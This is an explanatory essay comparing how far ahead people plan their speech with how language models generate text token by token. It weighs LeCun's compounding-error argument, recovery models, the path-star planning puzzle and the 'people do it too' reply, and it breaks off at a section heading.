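# How far ahead people plan what they say, and what this means for arguments against word-by-word text generation

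## How people and language models produce a sentence

For decades, psycholinguists have studied how people put what they want to say into words, a process called language production. At first they mainly collected slips of the tongue, and later they timed people as they described pictures. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences one word or piece of a word at a time. Critics argue that nobody can rely on such text to be true, fitting or tactful, because the model produces each word before the rest of the sentence exists. A common reply is that people talk this way too. Whether this reply is good depends on how much people have prepared when they start to speak, and on how much a model has computed when it produces a word.

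### From idea to speech

Much of the research on speaking starts from the model that the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt set out in *Speaking* (1989). Its stages are, in order, forming a message, grammatical encoding, sound encoding and articulation. The sentence "The tailor is cutting the dress" can illustrate them. It was the expected description of one of the pictures of simple events that Konopka (2025) showed English speakers in *Scope of Message Planning*.

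The message is the idea that the speaker wants to express, before any choice of words or word order. Here it contains, in no order, an act of cutting that is happening now, the tailor who is doing it and the dress being cut. Levelt divides forming a message into two parts. In macroplanning, the speaker chooses a purpose and the information that will serve it, and can leave out details such as the colour of the tailor's shirt. In microplanning, the speaker gives that information a perspective by deciding what the sentence is about, what the listener already knows and what is new.

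Grammatical encoding means choosing words and building the sentence structure that orders them. For each concept, the speaker retrieves a memory entry that holds a word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. Levelt calls this entry a lemma. The lemma for *cut* requires a subject that names the cutter and an object that names the thing being cut. A speaker who makes the tailor the subject produces an active sentence, while one who starts with the dress has to say "The dress is being cut by the tailor".

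Sound encoding means retrieving the sound forms of the chosen words and preparing to pronounce them. *Tailor* has two syllables with the stress on the first, *cutting* is a stem plus an ending, and *dress* will probably carry the main stress of the sentence. One reason to treat this as a separate stage is that it can go wrong separately. In a taped college interview that Levelt analyses, a student tells an examiner that he doesn't know "the way... play well enough, sir". The student presumably didn't intend to say *way*. Levelt's explanation is that the student chose *play* and *well* correctly, but their sounds ran together.

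In articulation, finally, the muscles of the chest, larynx and mouth carry out the plan.

At the same time, speakers monitor their speech, checking it for errors before or after it comes out. Levelt proposes that they do this with the same comprehension system they use to understand other people, and that they apply it both to their audible speech and to the pronunciation plan, which he also calls internal speech. In one of his examples, a speaker describing a pattern says "is a v-, a horizontal line". The speaker stops at the first sound of *vertical*, which suggests that they noticed the wrong word before they finished saying it.

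Psycholinguists still argue about how separate the stages are. In Levelt's model, information flows mostly from message to sound, and speakers detect problems at later stages only by monitoring their speech. Rival models, beginning with Gary Dell's work in the 1980s, allow activity at the sound stage to feed back and influence which word is chosen. Both camps accept roughly the same stages, which is enough to ask which parts of a sentence are ready at a given time.

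### How the stages overlap

The timing of ordinary conversation makes it unlikely that speakers plan the whole message, then the whole sentence structure, then all the sounds before they start to speak. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) puts the rate of fluent speech at two or three words a second, or a third to half a second per word. It also reports that people can start to name a clear picture of an object within about 600 milliseconds of seeing it, including the time taken to recognise the object. Even allowing for that recognition time, a speaker who prepared each word only after finishing the last one would still fall behind almost at once, and a speaker who prepared everything first would leave a long silence before every sentence.

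People speak the early part of an utterance while still preparing the later part, which is called incremental production. While a speaker is saying *The tailor*, the sounds of *is cutting* may be nearly ready, the speaker may be selecting the word *dress*, and the message may still lack some detail of the dress. Each fragment goes through the stages in order, but different fragments are at different stages at the same time.

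According to Levelt, the later stages can run side by side only because they are largely automatic and don't compete for attention. Forming the message and monitoring both need attention. A fluent speaker thinks about what to say, but hardly ever about where to put the object of a verb, and not about each of the fifteen or so speech sounds they produce every second.

Incremental production also requires some looking ahead, though Levelt argues that it should be little. *Sixteen* is stressed on its second syllable when said alone but on its first in "sixteen dollars", so the speaker must know something about the stress of *dollars* before saying *sixteen*. Thoughts also don't always come in the order that grammar requires. Someone who thinks first of last week, then of Amsterdam, then of John playing there will normally say "Last week John played in Amsterdam", and has to keep the city in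 memory while saying the words that come before it.

How far ahead people plan depends on the stage of planning. Planning scope is how much of an utterance the speaker has prepared at a given stage when speech begins. Konopka stresses that the scope of the message and the scope of the sentence can differ. A speaker could have a whole event in mind, such as a tailor cutting a dress, but have prepared the sounds of only the first word or two.

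### How researchers measure planning scope

Researchers cannot observe a plan directly, so they make a later part of an utterance harder or easier to produce and look for effects before the speaker reaches it.

The simplest measure is onset latency, the time from seeing a picture or question to starting to speak. If people take longer to begin saying "The tailor" when the dress is more complicated, they must have been processing the dress before they spoke. But onset latency combines the time spent on every stage, so it can't show by itself whether the delay came from the idea, the word or the sound.

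Eye movements help show how people plan a sentence, because speakers tend to look at what they are preparing to mention. According to *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation*, speakers divide their gaze between the characters in a picture for roughly the first 400 to 600 milliseconds, then look at them in the order they will mention them. Researchers commonly interpret the early phase as taking in the event and the later phase as finding the words, although the boundary between the two is open to dispute.

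In a third method, the speaker hears or reads an irrelevant word, called a distractor, while preparing to speak. A distractor close in meaning to the intended word usually slows people down, while one close in sound often speeds them up. If *skirt* delays the start of "The tailor is cutting the dress" more than an unrelated word does, the speaker was probably already selecting *dress*. Bock (1996) notes in *Language production* that the timing is hard to interpret, because understanding the distractor also takes time and it is uncertain exactly where that process interacts with the process of speaking.

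Slips of the tongue are the oldest evidence. One speaker in Bock's review said "You just count wheels on a light", meaning "lights on a wheel". The speaker must have had *wheel* available three words before it was due. The plural ending stayed where it belonged, so the speaker seems to have placed endings separately from the words they attach to. However, slips are rare. Bock gives fewer than one wrongly selected word in a thousand, and fewer than four sound errors in ten thousand words. Slips are also easy to miss. In one test she cites, trained listeners missed most of the slips in a recorded discussion. The four methods have different faults, so a result is more trustworthy when several of them agree.

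### How a language model produces the same sentence

A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, including one that marks the end of the text.

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in a text and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would continue the text. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numerical settings so that, across an enormous collection of writing, the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training shifts the probabilities towards answers that people or automatic graders rate well. The settings normally stay fixed when somebody uses the model.

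A standard formula turns the scores into a probability distribution over next tokens. If token *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. Take the unfinished text "The tailor is cutting the", and pretend for simplicity that only three continuations exist, with scores of 3 for *dress*, 2 for *cloth* and 1 for *sleeve*. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so a lower temperature favours the leading candidate more heavily.

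The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. (It can also take the most probable token every time.) Suppose it draws *dress*. The software adds this to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new distribution that gives a high probability to a full stop or perhaps *with*. The loop continues until the software picks the end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Producing text one token at a time, with each choice based on all earlier tokens, is called word-by-word generation, or autoregressive generation in the technical literature.

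At each step, a language model's calculation can use all the preceding text, including the user's question and everything the model has produced so far, up to a maximum length called the context window. In practice, the software also stores intermediate results from earlier positions so that later steps don't have to recompute them. Having the text available doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. Levelt assumes that human speakers, by contrast, keep a record of the conversation but hold only a small part of it in working memory at any moment.

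The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". This is a general rule of probability and isn't specific to language models. It can describe the output of any speaker, including someone who composes every sentence in full before speaking.

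### Order, preparation and revision

The phrase "word by word" tends to conflate three questions. The first is the order in which words come out. People and language models are alike here, since a person can say only one word at a time and a model's generation loop adds only one token at a time.

People who produce words one at a time can differ in how far ahead they have planned. An actor reciting a monologue knows the last line before saying the first, while a child telling a story may have no idea how it ends. A listener can't always tell these cases apart from the sequence of words. Similarly, the loop of a language model produces one word at each step, but this doesn't show what the calculation inside a step works out about later words. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out.

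Writers, speakers and language models differ in how far they can take words back. A novelist may start a chapter without a plan and delete the opening the next day, so poor preparation does little harm to the reader. A speaker's monitoring may catch a word before it is spoken, but after that the speaker can only correct it aloud, and the listener hears both versions. In a language model's basic loop, a token stays in the text once added and influences everything after it, though the model can produce a correction later, as a speaker can. Developers can also let a model write a draft that readers don't see, so some tokens that the loop cannot remove may never reach a reader.

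Words already produced limit what can fittingly follow. This limit, called commitment, makes preparation matter more when revision is hard. It begins early; Levelt notes that once the student in the interview had started with *I*, he needed a verb that would take *I* as its subject. That restriction is mild, and English offers many ways around it. Opening with "Yes" when the correct answer is "no" creates a much more serious problem.

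### Accurate and tactful speech

Speech is accurate when it is true and expresses no more certainty than the speaker has grounds for. Errors can arise at different stages of producing a sentence. If someone mistakenly believes that the tailor is cutting a curtain, the message itself is wrong, and choosing words carefully will not correct it. A speaker can also have the right message but select the wrong word, as when someone says *left* but means *right*.

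Tact is saying what needs to be said while sparing the hearer's feelings and standing. Keeping quiet about something the hearer needs to know isn't tactful in this sense, and neither is telling a pleasant falsehood.

The student's answer is a fair example of speech that is both. The examiner had asked whether *Othello* was a tragedy of circumstance or of character. A second examiner had asked almost the same question some minutes earlier, and the student had admitted that he didn't know. Pointing this out would have been accurate, but it would have shown that the first examiner hadn't been listening. On Levelt's reading, the student used the long silence to weigh that option and decided against it, saying only that he didn't know the play well enough. This is a reconstruction from a transcript, and nobody can check what the student was thinking. If it is right, the answer's tact came mostly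 from the message the student planned before choosing his words, and his slip over *play* didn't make it less tactful.

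## The arguments against word-by-word generation, and the reply that people do it too

If the student's answer was tactful because he had planned his message before choosing his words, then a system that picks one word at a time seems likely to have trouble being tactful. This suspicion is older than language models, and psychologists first argued about it in connection with people.

### Lashley's case against chains

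In the early twentieth century, John Watson and other American behaviourists held that a sequence of actions is a chain of reflexes, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007, *The problem of serial order in behavior*). In speech, saying *the* would trigger *tailor*, which would trigger *is*, and so on to the end of the sentence, with no plan for the whole.

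In 1951 Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, attacked the theory that sensory feedback from each movement triggers the next. Rosenbaum and colleagues sort his evidence into three kinds. Movements can continue when their sensory feedback is interrupted. Some sequences run too fast for feedback to trigger each movement; *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives typing and playing a musical instrument as examples. And mistakes often show that a later item was already prepared, as *wheel* was when a speaker said "wheels on a light".

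Lashley also made the point about language, using a sentence that begins "The mill-wright on my right thinks it right that some conventional rite" and goes on to say that this rite should symbolise every man's right to write as he pleases. The sound *rite* occurs six times and is followed by a different word each time, such as *thinks* or *should*, so something besides the previous word must determine which word comes next. In extracts that the linguistics blog Language Log printed in *Ideas and actions* (2014), Lashley rejects any theory that derives grammar from "direct associative linkage of the words" and writes that "The order is imposed by some other agent." According to *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995), he thought that several responses become active at once and that a general schema for the action puts them in order.

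Lashley was arguing against a theory in which only the preceding item matters, so his argument doesn't refute large language models. Some computer models are like that theory, such as a trigram model, which chooses each word based on the two before it. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that a test which looks at four or more words at a time can easily tell a trigram model's output from grammatical text. When a large language model reaches the fourth *rite* in Lashley's sentence, its calculation can use all the earlier words, including *conventional*.

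Only the evidence about people still holds. Rosenbaum and colleagues add the later finding that people can take more time to begin a longer or more complex sequence of movements, so they must be preparing more than the first movement.

### What the order of output rules out

For any way of producing texts, some next-word predictor would produce exactly the same texts exactly as often. This follows because the rule that multiplies next-word probabilities to give the probability of a text holds for every distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the chain-rule defence. This mathematical result favours the models against the objection that one word at a time is the wrong way to write a coherent text, which even a reader who accepts that a language model isn't a chain may raise.

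Suppose a speaker always composes a full sentence before speaking, and says "The tailor is cutting the dress" 70 per cent of the time and "The dress is being cut by the tailor" the other 30 per cent. A next-word predictor can produce the same sentences at exactly the same rates. It starts with *The*, continues with *tailor* with probability 0.7 or *dress* with probability 0.3, and then has only one possible next word at each step. It never chooses a whole sentence, yet no listener could tell the two apart from their words, however many sentences they heard. So producing text one word at a time doesn't by itself rule out any kind of text, including text that another author would have planned in full.

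The result guarantees that the right probabilities exist. It doesn't guarantee that a model can compute them, and sometimes that is very hard. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author who picks two primes first, multiplies them and then writes the sentence has no trouble with it. A model that has to write the product first and the factors afterwards must factor the number, which researchers generally assume to be infeasible when the two primes are large and random. In this case it really does matter that the author settled the end before the beginning. (A person who came to the sentence halfway through would be just as stuck.)

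The same difficulty arises with more ordinary requests. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the chance that a text of a given length will end in the word "love". Calculating it exactly means adding up the probabilities of every text of that length with that ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of ten tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² such texts. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out more generally that each next-token step can take little computation even when finding the single most probable complete text is hard. These results concern exact answers in the worst case. A writer who wants to end on "love" can manage with a rough idea of which openings lead there, and a rough estimate may be enough for a model too.

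### Errors that compound

The best-known argument against language models grants that a perfect next-word predictor could write anything, and turns to imperfect ones. Its main advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, starts from the tree of all possible token sequences, which contains a smaller tree of correct answers. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text out of the smaller tree. If a text that has left never returns, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

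P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model goes wrong at one step in a hundred (e = 0.01), the chance that a 200-token answer (n = 200, or about 150 words) is wholly correct is P = 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success drops to a half at a length of roughly 0.69/e, which is about 70 tokens when e is 1 per cent and 700 when it is 0.1 per cent. LeCun concludes that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

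The algebra is fine, and part of it is more general than LeCun needs. Let eₜ be the probability that token t spoils an answer that was sound until then. The chance of a wholly sound answer is

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

and this holds for any author at all, including a human one. What makes the chance collapse is the further premise that eₜ stays at about the same size however long the answer gets. The size matters too, and LeCun's slide gives no value for e. At one error in a million tokens, a 2,000-token answer would be correct 99.8 per cent of the time.

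Applying the formula to people is a useful check. Bock puts the rate of wrongly selected words in speech at under one in a thousand. If it were exactly one in a thousand, and slips were independent, a speaker would have an even chance of getting through about 700 words, or four to six minutes of fluent talk, without one. Longer talks can still be useful because most slips do little harm and speakers can correct many of those that matter.

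In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun calls one of his premises, the independence of errors, "a very strong assumption". The marketing news site PPC Land reports that by September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors" next to the formula, but still had the conclusion that the models are doomed.

An invented example shows how much the assumption of independence matters. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine subjects out of ten, and on the tenth gets one token in ten wrong. Averaged over all subjects, its error rate is still 1 per cent per token, but 90 per cent of its 200-token answers are entirely correct, against 13 per cent if the errors were spread evenly. The remaining answers are almost certain to contain errors. A user would want to know which subject was the bad one, and the average error rate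 wouldn't show that.

### Getting back on track

The other premise is that an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that an early mistake stays in the text and may affect the rest of the reasoning, which is a reason to believe this premise. But a model can still correct the mistake, for instance by writing "that is wrong, because" and then explaining why.

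Miranda proposes a simple alternative that allows for this. At any moment the text is either on track or off track. If it is on track, the next token takes it off with probability e, as before. If it is off track, the next token brings it back with probability r, the recovery rate. Writing pₜ for the probability of being on track after t tokens, we get

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − e) + (1 − pₜ)r

In the long run this settles where as many texts leave the track as return to it, that is, where pe = (1 − p)r. Solving for p gives

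p = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the long-run share of time on track is 0.05/0.06, or 83 per cent. At r = 0.01 it is 50 per cent, and at r = 0 the model reduces to LeCun's formula and p falls towards zero. With r = 0.05, p is very close to its long-run value after 200 tokens. So even a modest chance of recovery stops the exponential decline, and once p has levelled off, the length of the answer hardly affects it.

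However, 83 per cent is the chance of being on track at a given moment. With these numbers, a 200-token answer still has only a 13 per cent chance of never going off track. On average it goes off track about 1.7 times, for about 20 tokens each time, and the reader sees all of these departures unless somebody removes them.

How much a wrong turn matters depends on what the text is for. In a long calculation where only the last line counts, a wrong turn that is later corrected just adds time. In a proof, a false step does no harm if the author replaces it, but leaving it in makes the proof invalid even if the last line is true. Mistakes in instructions are worse, because a reader may take the wrong dose before reaching the correction. Insults are probably the worst case, because someone who hears "You were hopeless. Sorry, I mean that you were nervous" will remember the first sentence despite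 the correction.

The two-state model also uses the same recovery rate for every error, which is optimistic. If a language model writes a false date because it learned the wrong one, nothing later in the answer is likely to reveal the mistake, so r for this error may be close to zero. Arithmetic slips are easier to recover from because a second calculation can expose them.

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set off a long argument about whether models can realistically recover from their mistakes. A commenter who sided with LeCun pointed out that these models learn from text written by people. Once a model playing chess writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it has to continue from a situation not found in chess books, and it does so as if the statement were true. The commenter thought that learning to recover would take a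 collection of mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet. Another commenter replied that models which write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the claim that the chance of error only ever goes up must be false.

The first commenter then fell back on a different claim, that a model's text drifts away from human text as it gets longer. The mathematics is sound. If two sources of text differ even slightly in their habits, then as a sample from one gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable under the other than the other's own samples are. But the same is true of two human authors if one writes *whilst* a little more often. As the post's author replied, what matters is whether an answer makes sense, not whether it is easy to tell apart from a typical internet writer's text.

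In the interview *AI for the Real World*, LeCun calls written reasoning "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" towards reasoning. This is a much weaker complaint than the one on the slide, because an inefficient remedy may still work.

### What the tests have found

Measuring e and r could settle the matter, but the work from 2025 and 2026 offers more models of error than measurements. Miranda sets out the right test but reports no results. The test is to plot success against length for a model whose work an automatic checker can verify, and see whether LeCun's curve or the two-state curve fits better. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 model complete sentences to explore informally whether training pulls a model back towards the truth.

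The fullest case against the formula comes from Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They start from the fact that models produce coherent text thousands of tokens long, which would be close to a miracle if e were 0.01: at 2,000 tokens the formula gives a chance of about two in a billion. Their explanation is that most tokens are easy and the risk falls on a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They cite measurements by other researchers in which only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. With k key tokens in a text of n, they replace LeCun's formula with

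P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest.

Suppose 18 of our 200 tokens are key and carry all the errors, with the average error rate still at 1 per cent. Then each key token goes wrong one time in nine, and the chance of a correct answer is (8/9)¹⁸, or 12 per cent, which is no better than if the errors were spread evenly. Concentrating the errors can help only in longer texts, and only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text does. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, perhaps levelling off once the main facts are in place. But they suggest elsewhere in the paper that the proportion of key tokens stays at 9 per cent in longer texts. If so, k grows in step with n, and the chance of a correct answer still declines exponentially.

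They also rely on the success of majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. In one experiment they cite, this raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, by 17.9 points. They take this to show that errors don't compound uniformly, but it shows that failed attempts go wrong in different ways.

If 40 per cent of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread over dozens of different numbers, the right answer gets the most votes, even if LeCun's formula holds exactly for each attempt. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their account is a synthesis and that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

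Each error may also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this with a failure rate at step t of roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with no earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect. With q and c both at 0.01, the failure rate rises from 1 per cent at the first step to about 7 per cent at the two-hundredth. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit q or c to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that the damage should depend on the kind of text. In code, where most lines depend on nearby ones, an error tends to stay local, while in a poem an early error can spoil the whole. This result is also theoretical, derived from assumptions about which parts of a text depend on which.

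The evidence is enough to reject the formula as a general law, because models sometimes recover from errors and their errors needn't be independent. But we can't tell from it how reliable a long answer will be.

### Training that discourages planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan think that the dispute over compounding errors misses the more basic question of whether training teaches a model a good plan in the first place. LeCun's formula describes a model that usually produces the right next token and occasionally a wrong one. Such a model might have learned a good plan and only make mistakes in carrying it out, in which case a program that checks its output and backs up after errors could correct them.

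They suspect a standard training method called teacher forcing. At every position, the model receives the correct text up to that point, instead of its own output, and has to predict the next token. The correct text may reveal so much that the model can predict most tokens without learning to plan.

To test this they designed a small puzzle. Picture a central point with several paths leading out from it, none of which branch or cross. Every point has a number. The model receives a list of all the links in random order, followed by the numbers of the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. Say the start is 17, the goal is 24 and there are two paths:

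17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 5

17 → 91 → 30 → 77 → 24

The correct answer is 17, 91, 30, 77, 24. The only hard part is choosing between 42 and 91, since 17 links to both and nothing nearby shows which leads to the goal. It is easy to solve by working backwards. Only 77 leads to 24, only 30 leads to 77, and only 91 leads to 30, so 91 must come after 17. The model has to work out the end of its answer before it writes the beginning.

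During training, the model has already been shown 91 when it has to predict 30, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 91. It can get 77 and then 24 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The model soon learns the cheat, and from then on these tokens teach it nothing about working backwards.

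That leaves the first step, 91, as the only token from which the model could learn the real method. The method itself takes several steps, and the model gets the first token right reliably only if it has all of them right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find one combination in 100,000, with no feedback to show that it was getting closer.

The researchers got the results they predicted. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger one already trained on English text (GPT-2 large), and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 puzzles. All the models fitted their training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape and size, they did no better than picking a path at random, which succeeds about 50 per cent of the time with two paths and 20 per cent with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step,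 the models followed that path almost flawlessly, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, notes that the failure appears even with two paths of five points.

Two changes to the training helped. In one, the researchers hid the correct answer, so the model had to predict every token of the answer from the puzzle alone. Most of the puzzles then became too hard to learn, but the models solved some easier ones, learning the last points of the path first. In the other, the models wrote the path from goal to start, and even those trained from scratch could solve the puzzle while still producing one token at a time. The problem was therefore what the training taught the models, and writing the path from start to goal mattered only because it put the hardest token first.

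It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the puzzle. Cao and Vempala prove a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They show that if training minimises the error in predicting the next token, a large enough recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) will produce stretches of k tokens that no test of limited size can distinguish from real ones. This holds for any k, and the network size needed doesn't depend on the length of the document. Checking that a path ends at the goal is a simple test, so a network that met these conditions closely enough would have to pass it.

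The two results are compatible. Cao and Vempala assume that training finds a model with nearly the lowest possible error on the whole range of texts, while the models in the path puzzle had no error on the examples they had seen but a large error on new ones. The theorem shows that predicting the next token is a good enough goal, but ordinary training can fail to reach it, as it did in the puzzle. Whether it fails in practice depends largely on how often real text has a difficult opening and an easy continuation, like the puzzle, and on whether the model sees other examples that teach the missing skill.

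### The argument from commitment

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories may be such a case. A novel might open with a conflict, then give a backstory, and end with a resolution that draws on the backstory. Its author has to have the backstory in mind while writing the conflict. They conjecture that a model trained in the usual way would learn to write resolutions that follow from the text so far, but not to prepare for them, so it would force contrived endings onto arbitrary beginnings. They say this would be difficult to test.

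Their example leads to an argument that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Whether an opening fits often depends on what comes later, and by then the author is committed to the opening. If the author hasn't chosen the ending when producing the opening, it seems that only luck can make the two fit.

Suppose a woman asks a colleague how her talk went, and he begins, "The first half was very clear." This is kind and may well be true, but it will make her wonder about the second half. Unless he can praise that half too, he must either say it was confusing or let her infer it from his silence. If he had foreseen this, he might have started with the talk's main idea. No single word in his opening was a mistake, so counting errors token by token would miss the problem.

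The argument is weakest where it moves from "hasn't chosen the ending" to "only luck". A good opening has to leave good endings available, but a writer can manage that without settling on one. Chess players choose sensible first moves without knowing the final position. The same point follows from the factorisation result, because the correct probability of an opening already takes into account everything that could follow it. A model with the right probabilities would therefore begin "The first half" as often as a tactful writer who knew where the sentence was going.

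This makes the disagreement a factual one about whether the calculation behind each token takes enough account of what might follow. The fact that a model hasn't yet drawn its later tokens doesn't settle the question. Some experiments have looked for information about later words inside models, and the strength of the argument from commitment depends on their results.

### The reply that people do it too

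The simplest form of the reply is that people also speak one word at a time, often without knowing how their sentence will end, and still manage to be truthful and polite. This is enough to refute the claim that nothing produced word by word can be reliable, because a single counterexample disproves a general claim, however the counterexample works.

Most critics make a narrower claim about language models, and the reply that people do it too needs more support against that claim. Scott Alexander offers a sophisticated version of the reply in the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. According to predictive coding, a theory that many neuroscientists favour, the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next and adjusting itself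 when it is wrong. This doesn't mean that a person doing a sum is thinking about sense data. Likewise, training a model to predict tokens doesn't show that it calculates only with statistics about which token tends to follow which. Alexander mentions research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its position in the line with a curved, spiral-like structure in six dimensions, which would have been hard to guess from the training goal.

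Alexander's essay is about learning and doesn't discuss how people speak. It is most relevant to Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument. If brains learn by prediction and people can still plan, then learning by prediction doesn't have to prevent planning. But people also learn by acting and seeing what happens. One commenter in the LessWrong debate argued that this is the main difference between people and models trained purely to imitate, because people who learn by doing get practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Developers now also train models in other ways, which narrows the difference but may not remove it.

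The reply defends language models against the arguments about compounding errors and commitment only if three things are true. The first is that people and models plan about equally far ahead. If speakers normally settle the whole message first and leave only the wording for later, while a model has prepared nothing beyond the next token, the comparison fails even though both produce one word at a time. The answer may also differ between planning the message and planning the sounds.

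For the reply to work, people's words must also commit them about as much as a model's words commit it. A speaker can change course on seeing the listener's face, which a model can't do, but a model may be able to write a hidden draft first. Depending on which matters more, preparing little could be riskier for the speaker or for the model.

Finally, the reply works only if speech produced this way is good enough. If people plan little and are often inaccurate or hurtful as a result, then the criticism applies to people as well as to models. The standard depends on the use. Friends chatting over lunch forgive a great deal, but many people use language models for letters, reports and medical questions, where a careful person would write a draft, come back to it later and revise it. For these uses, showing that a model's answer is about as well planned as conversation may not be much of a defence.

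## How much of the idea is settled before speech begins

People could plan further ahead when forming the message than at any other stage of speaking, because they can have an idea before they have the words for it. A speaker who says "The tailor" may already have the whole event in mind, or may have thought only of the tailor so far.

### Two accounts of message planning

Scholars have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how much of an idea is settled before speech begins. In 1880 the German linguist Hermann Paul proposed that speakers prepare the ideas behind a sentence one after another, in the order of the words. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, held that a sentence starts as one whole idea, which the speaker then turns into a sequence of words. *Watching the eyes when talking about size* (Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus, 2006) reports that the two men argued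 about it for almost 40 years.

Paul's view survives as linear message planning, in which the speaker thinks of the tailor and finds the word *tailor*, then thinks of the cutting and finds the verb, then does the same for the dress. These steps can overlap a little, but the message never gets far ahead of the words. Wundt's view survives as hierarchical message planning, in which the speaker outlines who did what to whom before looking for the first word.

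Production is incremental on both accounts, so people can start talking before they have found the word *dress*. The accounts differ on whether the speaker has thought of the dress by then. This matters for the argument from commitment. After saying "The tailor", a speaker who plans linearly has committed to a sentence about the tailor without knowing what the claim will be, while one who plans hierarchically knows roughly what the claim is and has only the rest of the wording left to choose.

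English is a good language for testing the two accounts because its grammar gives speakers little reason to look ahead. As Konopka points out, the object normally comes last, *the tailor* has the same form whatever follows it, and speakers have time to think about the dress while saying the beginning of the sentence. If English speakers still think about the dress early, grammar is probably not the reason.

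### The first half-second of looking

Much of the evidence comes from eye movements. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the eyes say about speaking*, tracked people's eyes as they described pictures of simple events, such as lightning striking a church. Another group only had to understand the events. The two groups' first eye movements were similar, which suggests that the speakers also began by working out what was happening. Griffin and Bock concluded that speakers choose the subject of a sentence from their understanding of the event, not just from what stands out most. The speakers then looked at each thing less than a second before naming it, even when the picture was reversed or the sentence had a different structure.

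This pattern suggested a way to test whether speakers plan hierarchically or linearly. An action such as cutting is usually visible only in how two things relate, so a speaker who plans hierarchically, by forming an outline, should divide their gaze between the tailor and the dress for up to about 400 milliseconds. A speaker who plans linearly should settle on the tailor within about 200 milliseconds. *Mapping "easy" and "hard" messages onto language* describes these patterns as slow and fast divergence, respectively, between looks at the two characters.

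Gleitman, January and colleagues (2007), in *On the give and take between event apprehension and utterance formulation*, obtained results that fit the linear account better. When they drew people's gaze to one character in a scene, that character was more likely to become the subject of the sentence. The verb could change too, so one speaker might say that a dog is chasing a man and another, describing the same scene, that the man is running away from the dog. Speakers also looked mainly at the eventual subject well before 400 milliseconds had passed.

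The test has a weakness, however. Konopka (2018), in *Encoding actions and verbs*, cites experiments in which people took in the gist of an event within as little as 37 milliseconds, although identifying the exact action takes longer. Speakers could therefore have a rough outline before they have moved their eyes at all, and a fast look at the tailor wouldn't show that they lacked one. A divided gaze is also ambiguous, since people may glance around a new picture without forming any plan. (The same speakers can show both patterns. Konopka and Meyer reported in 2014 that it depends on how easy the action is to interpret.)

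### A dress that needs distinguishing

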